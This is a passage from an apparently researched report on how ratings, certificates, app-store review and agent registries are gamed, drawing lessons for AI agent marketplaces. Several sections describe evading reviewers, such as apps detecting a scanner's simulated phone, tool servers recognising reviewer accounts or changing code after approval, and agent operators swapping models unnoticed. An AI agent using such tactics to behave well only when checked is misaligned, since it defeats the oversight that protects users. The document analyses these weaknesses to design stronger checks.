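But people can work out a secret formula by trying different inputs. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a phone lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Lenders can retrain a formula after such an attack, but the new one may be just as easy to game. In a simulation by the same researchers, repeated retraining alternated between two bad formulas, because each new formula corrected only for the gaming of the previous one.

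A marketplace can also publish part of its formula, but *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that finding the best part to reveal is intractable in general. A simpler approach is to adjust the rule to account for gaming and still keep it secret. In Kenya, the adjusted rule was at least as accurate as the ordinary one while both were secret, and it lost less accuracy when people could see the rules.

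*Improving Information*, by Frankel and Kartik, shows that a scorer should put less weight on data that people can manipulate than would seem best once the data is in. Lower weights discourage gaming, which makes the data more reliable and tempts the scorer to raise the weights again. The scorer has to keep them low, but competing lenders are likely to raise them, because each gains from using the most predictive weights available today.

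### When the issuer pays for the rating

Investors used to pay for bond ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began to charge the issuers instead. Moody's switched a few years before S&P, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase occurred among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

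Issuers can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hiring the most generous. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors of typical size 1, the highest of their estimates is too high by about 0.85 on average.

Ratings shopping did the most damage in structured products, which pool many loans and divide the income into slices. The top slice loses money only after the others are wiped out, so it can earn a triple-A rating, the highest grade, even when the loans are risky. A few banks arranged many of these deals, and an agency that refused a good rating could lose much future business. The banks also had access to the agencies' models, so they could design each deal to barely qualify for the rating they wanted, as strategic classification predicts.

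Agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). That figure doesn't prove a conflict of interest, because many people with no fees at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Griffin and Tang provide more direct evidence in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). Among 916 products built from pooled debts, they found that a leading agency often made the triple-A slice larger than its own main model supported. Products with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which is consistent with issuers shopping for favorable ratings.

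Reform did not change who pays the rating agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced annual examinations of the agencies, required them to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy, and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to structured products, much as Gujarat now assigns auditors. The final law instead required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

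Tougher rules didn't clearly make ratings more accurate either. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the law passed, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. An agency that fears punishment for generous ratings can protect itself by rating too harshly.

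### What carries over to agents

Credit scoring works partly because the data comes from lenders who risked their own money. An agent marketplace can similarly weight clients' reports by the amount paid, as flow scores do. But a client who lost $400 may agree to delete a complaint in return for a refund, so the marketplace should keep the original complaint on record even after a settlement. It also needs a rule for disputes that the client never answers, because many clients will be agents that no longer exist by the time an operator challenges their reports.

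A marketplace could easily copy the Kenyan method by paying testers to raise each component of an agent's rating by any means they can find, recording what each increase costs, and giving less weight to the components that are cheap to raise. It would have to repeat the tests, since a new tool can suddenly make a component much cheaper to raise.

Raising limits slowly also works for agents, but the increases must depend on elapsed time as well as the number of jobs completed. A credit card fraudster needs three years to build a three-year payment history, whereas an agent may be able to finish 200 small jobs in an afternoon. Unless marketplaces share their records, as lenders do through credit bureaus, an operator can reach the limit in each marketplace at the same time.

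The main difference between borrowers and agents is legal identity. A charge-off can stay on an American borrower's record for seven years, and the borrower can't simply drop the name and Social Security number attached to it, whereas an operator can whitewash an agent's record within minutes. Lenders are most exposed to bust-outs when the borrower is invented, but even then they can look for relatives, a car or a voter registration, none of which an agent has, though its operator may.

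## The record of certificate authorities

Several identity schemes for AI agents start with an operator proving that it controls a particular web address, which is easy to do. The method comes from web certificates, the signed files that let a browser open an encrypted connection to a website. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue these files, have to satisfy both auditors and a few browser makers, but some have failed badly.

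### What a web certificate proves

To get the most common type of certificate, the owner of a domain name applies to an authority, whose software replies with a random value to publish at that domain. If the value appears there, the applicant evidently controls the domain. The authority then signs the certificate, a file that ties the domain name to the applicant's public key. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the signature and confirms that the site holds the matching private key.

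The browser accepts the signature because the authority is on a list of those its maker has approved. Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement* explains that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, relies on audit statements to confirm that authorities follow its policy.

A certificate is not evidence of how a site's owner behaves. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe a payment agent about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster can register a look-alike domain and get a valid certificate for it, because the fraudster does control that domain. Authorities also issue certificates that name a verified organisation, but agents' web addresses rarely have them.

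The system was also only as secure as its weakest authority. According to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, browsers trusted about 600 authorities in 2011, and any of them could issue a certificate for any website. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in a year would be about 45%. A website gained little by choosing a careful authority, since an attacker could get a certificate for the same site through a careless one.

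### Three authorities that browsers stopped trusting

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, had an independent audit every year, and its website displayed a statement that it met the European standards. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first rogue certificate on 10 July.

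DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July but didn't promptly tell its customers or the government. Fox-IT's *Interim Report* lists 332 rogue certificates that DigiNotar found and revoked in three batches that month. Investigators later identified 531 in total and couldn't rule out more. One that DigiNotar had missed was valid for Google's subdomains, and attackers used it to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

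A user in Iran exposed the attack on 28 August by posting a warning from the Chrome browser. ITPro's *Certificate authority confirms hack after Gmail attack* attributes the warning to a new Chrome feature. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

Browser makers then removed DigiNotar entirely, because the intruder had tampered with the logs on the compromised servers and nobody could list every certificate the intruder had made. DigiNotar went bankrupt. It had been audited every year, yet investigators found weak administrator passwords, insufficient logging and no antivirus protection. Another authority, Comodo, had suffered a similar attack that March, but it held about a quarter of the market, and ENISA suggested that an authority of that size might be too large to fail.

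The browser makers did eventually expel Symantec, which was also a large authority. In 2015 it admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, some of them for Google's domains. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google found several more with public logs and "a few minutes of work". The total reached about 2,600, according to *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018). Google made Symantec log every certificate it issued.

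Boing Boing (2017) reported that an independent researcher found 108 more improper certificates in January 2017. Google's investigation started with 127 certificates and grew to at least 30,000. Böck explains in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* that outside companies had issued these through Symantec's systems without sufficient oversight, and that Symantec knew of some problems but hadn't disclosed them. Many of the 30,000 may therefore have gone to the right owners, but nobody could rely on the checks behind them. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* criticises Symantec for letting organisations without the appropriate audits issue its highest grade of certificate. Auditors' findings at Symantec itself revealed little about the work it had handed to others.

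Chrome withdrew trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, one release rejected certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017, and the next rejected the riskiest certificates, those issued before June 2016.

Entrust lost browsers' trust without any break-in. It misunderstood the rules for one type of certificate, then deliberately continued to issue certificates that broke them. Mozilla considered the original errors relatively minor but Entrust's response much worse. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) adds that Entrust's new commitments hardly differed from those it had made in 2020 and broken.

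Chrome rejects certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, and Mozilla set its cutoff at 30 November. Entrust arranged to keep vetting applicants for another authority, SSL.com, which issues the certificates and is responsible for any mistakes. The arrangement lets Entrust stay in the business, but it isn't whitewashing, because it is public and SSL.com risks its own standing.

Entrust also had an auditor, Deloitte. According to Mozilla's *Entrust*, a public incident report, one audit of Entrust's email certificates left out six of the master keys it should have covered. Entrust called the omission a mistake. An automated check of the audit report had found no errors.

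DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, counts 14 authorities that major browsers have distrusted since 2011, and attributes 68% of the cases to poor handling of compliance. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, examined more than 1,300 incidents and found several authorities whose business models favoured issuing certificates over following the rules.

### How Certificate Transparency works

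The logs that exposed Symantec's test certificates belong to a system called Certificate Transparency. It makes authorities' work public, so that outsiders can look for certificates that shouldn't exist. It works as follows:

1. The authority sends each certificate to public logs run by separate organisations. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to include it. Chrome rejects new certificates that lack such promises.
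2. The log computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the certificate. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. The log signs and publishes the root.
3. Anyone can ask for an inclusion proof, which shows that a certificate is in the log.
4. As the log grows, anyone can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the new root still covers all the old entries in their original order. The log can therefore add entries but can't quietly delete or rewrite them.
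5. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates they didn't request.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates and a browser needs proof that it contains number 3. The log supplies the hash of number 4, the combined hash of numbers 1 and 2, and the combined hash of numbers 5 to 8. The browser hashes number 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the outcome with the published root. Each extra hash doubles the number of certificates a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of n certificates needs about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million certificates and 30 for a billion.

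Certificate Transparency can't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and an attacker can use one until somebody notices it and acts. A domain owner who doesn't use a monitor may never find out. A dishonest log operator could also show different roots to different people, who would detect this only by comparing them.

A log also does not show whether the authority did its checks, because a certificate with the right name looks normal even if nobody verified the applicant. A commenter in *Google distrusts Symantec for mis-issuing 30,000 HTTPS certs* inferred that the logs could identify the first 127 certificates but not most of the 30,000.

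The same structure could protect other records about agents. A marketplace could make auditors log every audit when it begins, so an operator who failed two audits and passed a third couldn't hide the failures. The marketplace could also log complaints, which would make later deletions visible. But a log would preserve forged reviews along with honest ones.

### Revocation and shorter lifetimes

An authority that discovers a bad certificate can revoke it, either by adding it to a published list or by reporting it as revoked when a browser checks. Browsers often don't check, or don't clearly warn the user when they get no response. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can also block the check.

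Browser makers and certificate authorities set common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives further reasons not to rely on revocation. Checking whether a certificate has been revoked slows down web pages and reveals to a third party which sites people visit. The volume of requests can overwhelm the authorities' servers. Authorities must revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, but they don't consistently meet such deadlines.

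The ballot therefore shortens certificates' lives. Browsers enforce an expiry date reliably because it is written in the certificate itself. *Shorter certificates are coming* sets out the schedule:

| Date of issue | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

If a domain changes hands at a random point in a certificate's life, the old owner keeps a working certificate for another 199 days on average under the 398-day limit, but for less than 24 days under the 47-day limit. Authorities will also have to check domain control more often. Under the old rules they could rely on a check that was 398 days old, so the evidence behind a certificate could be up to 796 days old when the certificate expired. That maximum will fall to 57 days by 2029.

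Short validity periods would also help with agents' audit certificates, since a purchasing program that ignores revocation lists would still reject an expired certificate. Repeating a full audit every 47 days would mean almost eight a year, which few operators could afford. Instead, an auditor could sign a one-day statement each morning that the last audit still stands, and stop signing if it learned of a problem. The auditor could then withdraw its approval quickly, but the audit itself would be no more recent, so an operator could still change the model unnoticed.

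### The power to expel an issuer

All four browser makers that voted on the ballot (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. Twenty-five authorities voted in favour and five abstained. The authorities had limited room to refuse, because certificates that don't work on iPhones are hard to sell. Ristić (2025), in *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days*, recalls that they rejected shorter lifetimes before 2020, and Apple imposed the 398-day limit anyway.

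This threat gives an authority a reason to follow the rules even if its auditor is lenient. In the deterrence condition, L is close to the value of the authority's whole certificate business. Browser makers can also limit the harm to innocent websites by rejecting only certificates issued after a certain date. When Chrome did this to Entrust, it took the date from the signed promises in the transparency logs, so Entrust couldn't backdate new certificates to get around the ban.

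However, the decision depends on the judgement of a few companies and can take a long time. Google cited six years of failures when it acted against Entrust. For agents, a large marketplace or payment network could exercise similar power. But many marketplaces would earn a commission on the agents' sales, so expelling a popular agent or a lenient auditor would cost them money.

### Trust seals that attracted worse websites

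Some organisations went beyond domain control and certified websites' practices, selling seals that websites could display on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known of these organisations.

He took his measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested the sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

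| | Sites tested | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when he controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which can fail more of the tests.

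Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people its maker least wants. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A well-known shop gains $2,000 from it, because its customers already trust it, while a site that sells its users' addresses gains $20,000. If the certifier checks little, the site that sells addresses buys the seal and the shop may not. A strict check would reverse this by making the seal much more expensive, or impossible to get, for the bad site.

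TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change. A good early reputation can sustain such a seal for some time. Of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998, none was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, but by January 2006 the share was 3.4% of 1,554. (The full membership lists include less popular sites, so this figure isn't comparable with the 5.4%.)

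TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that its members were safer than other sites. A fairer objection is that the study measured something TRUSTe didn't certify, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Still, visitors were likely to read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

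BBBOnLine's rival privacy seal required more detailed checks, and 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. At the rate found among uncertified sites, about seven would have been, so the difference could be due to chance. The stricter checks also led to a backlog, and the programme later closed to new applicants.

Researchers could run the same comparison on AI agents by sending mystery clients to those with and without a certificate such as AIUC-1. If the certified agents failed as often as the others, relying parties would know to ignore the certificate.

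### Identity credentials for AI agents

New schemes for agents mostly certify identity or permission:

| Scheme | What it certifies | Who can revoke | Is conduct covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service, 2026 draft | Control of a domain, and the software version that the operator declares | The registration authority | No, it leaves this to others |
| Signed agent traffic | That a request came from the holder of a particular operator's key | The operator can retire the key, and a service can block it | No |
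| Payment credentials | That a person authorised an agent to spend within set limits | The person who gave permission | Only whether a payment stays within the limits |

The Agent Name Service follows the web model most closely. In the original design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), an agent's name included a skill such as document translation. The 2026 draft by Courtney and colleagues drops the skill and keeps only the domain and a version number. A registration authority verifies control of the domain, issues a certificate for the version and records the event in a public log that works like the certificate logs. The authority explicitly doesn't judge whether the agent behaves well. Separate auditors and scoring services are supposed to do that.

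The minimum registration requires little more than a domain, a version number and a working address, so the fraudster with the look-alike domain could register an agent too. A client that checked the agent's certificate, domain records and log entry would reach "Gold", the draft's highest level of verification. Gold describes only what the client checked, but relying parties could mistake it for a judgement of how good the agent is, much as visitors misread the trust seals. An identifier for the operator's legal organisation would help a client spot the impostor, but supplying one is optional.

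Reputation scores can follow the domain from one version to the next, so an operator can't escape a bad record by changing the version number, but it can buy a new domain, often for about $10 a year. The registration authority must revoke a registration when it detects that control of the domain has changed, and the draft sets a target of under five minutes for a revocation to take effect. Clients still have to check for revocations, and the 47-day limit doesn't apply to these certificates.

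The scheme's backers promise more than the draft provides. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it would launch the service as an open standard. It says users will be able to verify whether an agent's code and operational history remain "authentic and unchanged". Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, says the scheme lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which helped develop the standard and sells domain names, so the company stands to gain if every agent needs a domain.

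Under the draft, operators must register a new version whenever they change the software, but the log shows only which version they declared. Monitors compare an agent's public records and descriptions with the log but don't inspect the running model. Courtney and colleagues list technology for checking the running software as future work. An operator that switches to a cheaper model without declaring it could therefore keep a valid certificate.

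Signed traffic covers even less, but it helps a website identify which company's agent is calling. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, notes that some cloud agents already sign their requests, while others work inside a customer's own browser or app and may look exactly like the customer. A service that trusted only signed agents would still get unsigned ones through its ordinary login page. Loosemore therefore recommends safeguards on the actions themselves, such as a spending cap, an undo option, and a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible.

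Payment networks build some of these limits into the credential. In the World Economic Forum article *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar describes proof that a particular person authorised an agent, with a spending limit that the person can withdraw at any time. He cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as early contributions. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. His article offers no evidence of how well these systems resist fraud.

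Such a credential mainly protects the payer and the bank. If the purchasing program has permission to spend $400 on invoice checking, an attacker who takes control of it can't spend $4,000. But the program can still spend the $400 on an agent that delivers nothing, and the credential will correctly show that the owner authorised the payment.

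## The record of app-store review

Apple and Google verify who publishes an app, much as certificate authorities verify who controls a domain. They also examine the app itself, limit what it can do on a phone and can withdraw it later. Researchers and cheats have got past each of these controls, but an app that gets past one may still be stopped by another.

### The layers and their published figures

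A developer first needs an account. Google verifies developers so that a real person or company is accountable for each app. Apple charges an annual subscription, which the maker of one free app describes in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Both measures make whitewashing harder, because a developer who loses an account needs another identity or another subscription.

Software then scans each app. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company's software compares apps with each other and flags suspicious changes in updates, so that human reviewers can spend their time on harder cases.

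Once installed, the app runs in a sandbox that separates it from other apps' data, and it needs permission to use things like the camera or the contacts. Users' ratings may reveal problems that reviewers missed. The companies also keep checking after release. Google rechecks published apps, and its Play Protect software scans apps on users' phones and can warn the user or block an app. Apple removes apps from its store and can stop some from starting. In one month in 2026, it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps from illicit sources.

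| In 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Apps kept out | Over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions, including nearly 800,000 updates | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | Over 80,000 |
| Ratings and reviews blocked | Nearly 195 million of 1.3 billion | 160 million |

These figures count what the companies caught, so they don't show how much got through. Google blocked 1.75 million apps, down from 2.36 million in 2024. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports Google's explanation that its defences now deter people from submitting bad apps, but the number would also fall if its scanner missed more of them. heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* reports that Apple blocked 1.1 billion fraudulent customer accounts at sign-up, up from 711 million the year before, but later deactivated only 40.4 million, down from about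 130 million. The drop in deactivations could mean that fewer fake accounts now get in or that Apple finds fewer of those that do.

An independent team could settle the question by examining a random sample of published apps, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with auditors' readings.

### Two tests of the reviewers

Google's early scanner for Android apps, called Bouncer, checked both new apps and those already in the store. SiliconANGLE's *Google Bouncer* (2012) cites Google's statement that malicious downloads fell by 40% after Bouncer was introduced. But in 2012 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Jon Oberheide, found several ways for an app to detect whether it was running on a real phone or Bouncer's simulated one, according to IBTimes UK's *Lady Gaga Saves Android Users From Malicious Malware*. Such an app could behave well during the scan and misbehave on real phones.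 A scanner may therefore stop many careless attackers and still miss a careful one.

A year later, *Jekyll on iOS*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, showed that an app could also pass review because its harmful behaviour didn't exist yet. The researchers got an app approved for Apple's store, then remotely made its approved code do new things on a few phones they controlled. Despite the sandbox, the app could take photos, send messages and attack other apps. MacRumors' *Researchers Show How Apple's App Approval Process Can Be Beaten* (2013) reports that nobody outside the team downloaded the app and that Apple's reviewers ran it for only a few seconds, according to monitoring code inside it. A longer trial might have made no difference, because the researchers hadn't yet triggered the new behaviour. One approved app shows that the method worked, but not how often Apple's reviewers would have missed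 similar apps.

Apple said it had changed its phone software in response, without specifying how. But changes after approval remain common. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as calculators, and that their developers had then changed to commit financial fraud. It rejected only about 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories don't match exactly, but the figures suggest Apple catches much of this deception only after approval. Apple doesn't say how long the 59,000 apps had been available or how much their users lost.

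### Buying installs

An app with more installs looks more trustworthy, and developers can buy installs. In *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store*, Farooqi, Feal and colleagues (2020) tested this by ordering 500 installs of a simple voice memo app from each of three platforms that pay people to install apps. The platforms delivered 1,679 installs in total, with two platforms delivering theirs within two hours, and the store's public install count rose from zero to over 1,000. Only seven users pressed the record button a day after installing the app.

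Most of the users appeared to be real people who earned small sums this way. Depending on the platform, between 42% and 98% of them had at least one other app whose name mentioned money or rewards. Only a few installs came from simulated phones or data centres, so a check for bots would have missed nearly all the installs.

The researchers then monitored seven such platforms for three months in 2019 and found offers for 922 apps. The average payment depended on what users had to do:

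| Task | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Install and open the app | $0.06 |
| Register an account | $0.34 |
| Make a purchase in the app | $2.98 |

At six cents each, 1,000 installs cost about $60. A store could make gaming more expensive by giving more weight to purchases, although a developer who pays for fake purchases gets some of the money back as revenue. *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets* (2019), which includes interviews with four buyers of fake downloads, gives one reason developers pay for such tasks: paid workers produced more predictable results than advertising.

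Apps on these platforms did better in the store. On the platforms that don't vet developers, 16% of apps moved into a higher bracket of Google's public install count during their campaigns, compared with 2% of 300 ordinary apps over a similar period. Apps on the stricter platforms, where developers paid more often for activity inside the app, were also more likely to enter the store's top charts (7.5% against 3.1%). These are correlations, and developers who buy installs may also advertise in other ways. Google seems to have removed few of the bought installs, since counts fell for only 2% of apps on the unvetted platforms and none on the stricter ones.

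Farooqi and colleagues wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps. Three replied, and all said they hadn't known about the campaigns. One had hired outside marketing firms to find genuine users. If a store expelled every app with bought installs, it would punish some victims of fraud, and a developer could get a rival's app expelled by buying installs for it.

### Who buys fake reviews, and what they gain

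Martens and Maalej (2019), in *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, found 43 providers of fake app reviews. Of these, 34 sold reviews for money, and nine ran exchanges where developers earned credits by reviewing each other's apps. The researchers collected 60,431 fake reviews, mostly from screenshots that reviewers had uploaded as proof of their work, and found 8,607 of them among the published reviews in Apple's store. Apple's filters did not necessarily remove the other 86%. Some were duplicates, unreadable or not in English, and reviewers may never have posted others.

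Just 721 accounts had written the fake reviews that the researchers matched. Fakes are easier to detect when a few accounts write many of them, and a classifier found 91% of the fakes in a test where one review in ten was fake. But the researchers trained it on fakes they had found, so it may do worse against more careful sellers.

The best evidence on what fake reviews achieve comes from Amazon's store rather than an app store. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon could label the review a verified purchase. Feedback about agents that is grounded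 in real transactions can be faked in the same way.

Few of the products were new or badly rated. They averaged 4.4 stars when recruiting began, and only 94 were in their first month on sale. Their median age was five months, though, compared with 15 for their competitors, and almost none came from a well-known brand.

After recruiting began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Some of the extra sales were the reviewers' own purchases, but He and colleagues used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of manipulating ratings on sales, and found that it was large.

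After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products less than 60 days old, it passed 20% within two months. This is evidence against the claim that fake reviews help good new products find their first customers. Some customers may have given one star to correct an inflated rating, but that still means the product was worse than they had expected.

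Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews for these products, compared with 23% for their competitors, so it evidently recognised many of the fakes. But the median deleted review stayed up for 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. The products also kept their higher search positions for at least two months, and the researchers saw no sign that Amazon banned sellers. In the deterrence condition, L was little more than the loss of the reviews. Amazon could raise it by lowering a product's search position whenever it deletes fake reviews. An agent marketplace would also have to act much faster, because an agent can do thousands of jobs in 53 days.

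### Limiting the harm when review fails

Reviewers have to predict how an app will behave, whereas a sandbox restricts each action as it happens. A calculator that turns malicious after approval still can't read the user's messages if the phone never gives it access. The Jekyll app got around some of these limits, so a sandbox doesn't stop every attack. But Apple can repair a flaw in the sandbox for all apps at once, without having to identify the malicious ones.

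Removing a malicious app limits how long it can harm new users. If the app reaches 1,000 new users a day, removing it after three days instead of thirty leaves 3,000 victims rather than 30,000. Removal doesn't recover money or data the app has already taken.

A calculator app is easy to confine because it needs access to almost nothing. An agent that handles a company's invoices may have to read its email, open its contracts and pay its suppliers. A dishonest agent would use the same permissions to steal. Software can check whether the agent may send an email, but it can't easily check whether the user would have wanted that particular email.

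The company can still confine the agent to some extent. It can give the agent copies of the 2,000 invoices instead of the whole mailbox, and have a separate program make the payments the agent proposes, but only to known suppliers. The agent could then no longer send money to a stranger, though it could still approve an overcharge. The more an agent has to decide for itself whom to contact or pay, the less a fixed list of permissions can protect its user.

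### Directories run by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic now run directories of add-ons for their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these add-ons connect the assistant to a tool server, a program on the add-on developer's computers that offers actions such as searching notes or updating a customer record.

Both companies use labels to limit what a tool can do unnoticed. Anthropic makes developers separate tools that read data from tools that change it. Depending on the settings, Claude can then run the read-only tools freely and ask the user before running the others. Developers supply these labels, so a false one could let Claude take a harmful action without asking. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* state that labels don't replace access controls or human confirmation of irreversible actions. Both directories also ban tools that transfer money, which removes one of the largest risks but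 rules out add-ons that pay invoices.

To list an add-on in OpenAI's directory, a developer must verify an identity and, for a tool server, prove control of its domain. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the add-on then goes through automated checks, and a review team tests it using a demonstration account and eight test cases, five in which it should act and three in which it shouldn't. The developer supplies both the account and the cases, so a dishonest one could program its server to recognise the reviewers by their login, much as apps could recognise Bouncer. Reviewers would be harder to spot if they also used ordinary accounts.

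Whether OpenAI checks an add-on again depends on which part changes:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Skills or listing text | The developer uploads a new package, which goes through checks and review again |
| A tool's description or input format | A daily scan finds the change, and the old version stays in use until the new one passes |
| A new tool | Users can't reach it until it passes automated checks |
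| Server code behind an unchanged description | The change takes effect immediately, without a new submission |

The last row leaves a large gap because, according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company keeps a copy of each tool's description but not of the server's code. A server could start returning false data or keeping copies of what users send it, and the daily comparison would not detect the change. Wang and colleagues needed an ingenious design to change an approved app's behaviour, but the owner of a tool server only has to edit a program on their own computer. OpenAI investigates users' reports and can remove an add-on at any time, but users have to notice the problem first. Skills are easier to recheck because their files stay the same until somebody uploads new ones, and marketplaces such as ClawHub also scan them.

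Anthropic scans each submitted tool server automatically and, by default, lists it as "Community". If a server seems highly useful, Anthropic may then select it for "Verified" status, and reviewers test every tool on it. This focuses testing on the servers with the most users, but a little-used server with access to sensitive data may never get a hands-on test, even though its tools run the same way as a Verified server's.

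After a listing is published, a reviewer must approve edits to its name or description, and Anthropic promises "both initial and ongoing reviews" in its policy. Anthropic tells developers that it also measures how often each server fails, but a wrong answer returned promptly doesn't count as a failure. The dashboard that shows these failures also ranks servers by how many accounts have contacted them, including accounts that never finished signing in, and separately counts the accounts that used a tool. Judging by the prices of bought installs, the count of accounts that used a tool would probably cost more to inflate.

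One way to close the gap would be to prove that the approved version is the one running. Until such proof is available, a directory can send mystery clients through ordinary accounts. They would quickly expose a server that cheats everybody, but they would need about 700 calls for an even chance of catching one that cheats on one call in a thousand.

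## Measurements of an open agent registry, ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries where anyone can enter an agent and almost anyone can rate it. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic decide which add-ons appear in their directories. Every ERC-8004 entry and rating is public, so researchers can study all of them instead of a sample. The registries opened on Ethereum, a large blockchain, on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two blockchains with lower fees.

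### What the registries record

A blockchain is a record copied across many computers, so nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. People make entries from accounts, usually called wallets. Opening a wallet is free and requires no proof of identity. Each entry costs a fee, called gas, normally paid from the wallet in the blockchain's own currency. The registries are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain and apply the same rules to everyone.

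ERC-8004 defines three registries. In the identity registry, each agent has a number and a token that shows who owns it. The token points to a file in which the operator describes the agent and lists its services. The operator can change the file at any time, or sell the token. Feedback stays with the agent's number, so whoever buys the token also gets the ratings, even if they run entirely different software.

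The reputation registry stores clients' feedback on agents. Each record contains the agent's number, the client's wallet address, a value, and up to two tags that name what the value measures, such as uptime. It can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. A client can revoke a record, but it stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a guide to one version of the contracts, the tags and the linked file are optional.

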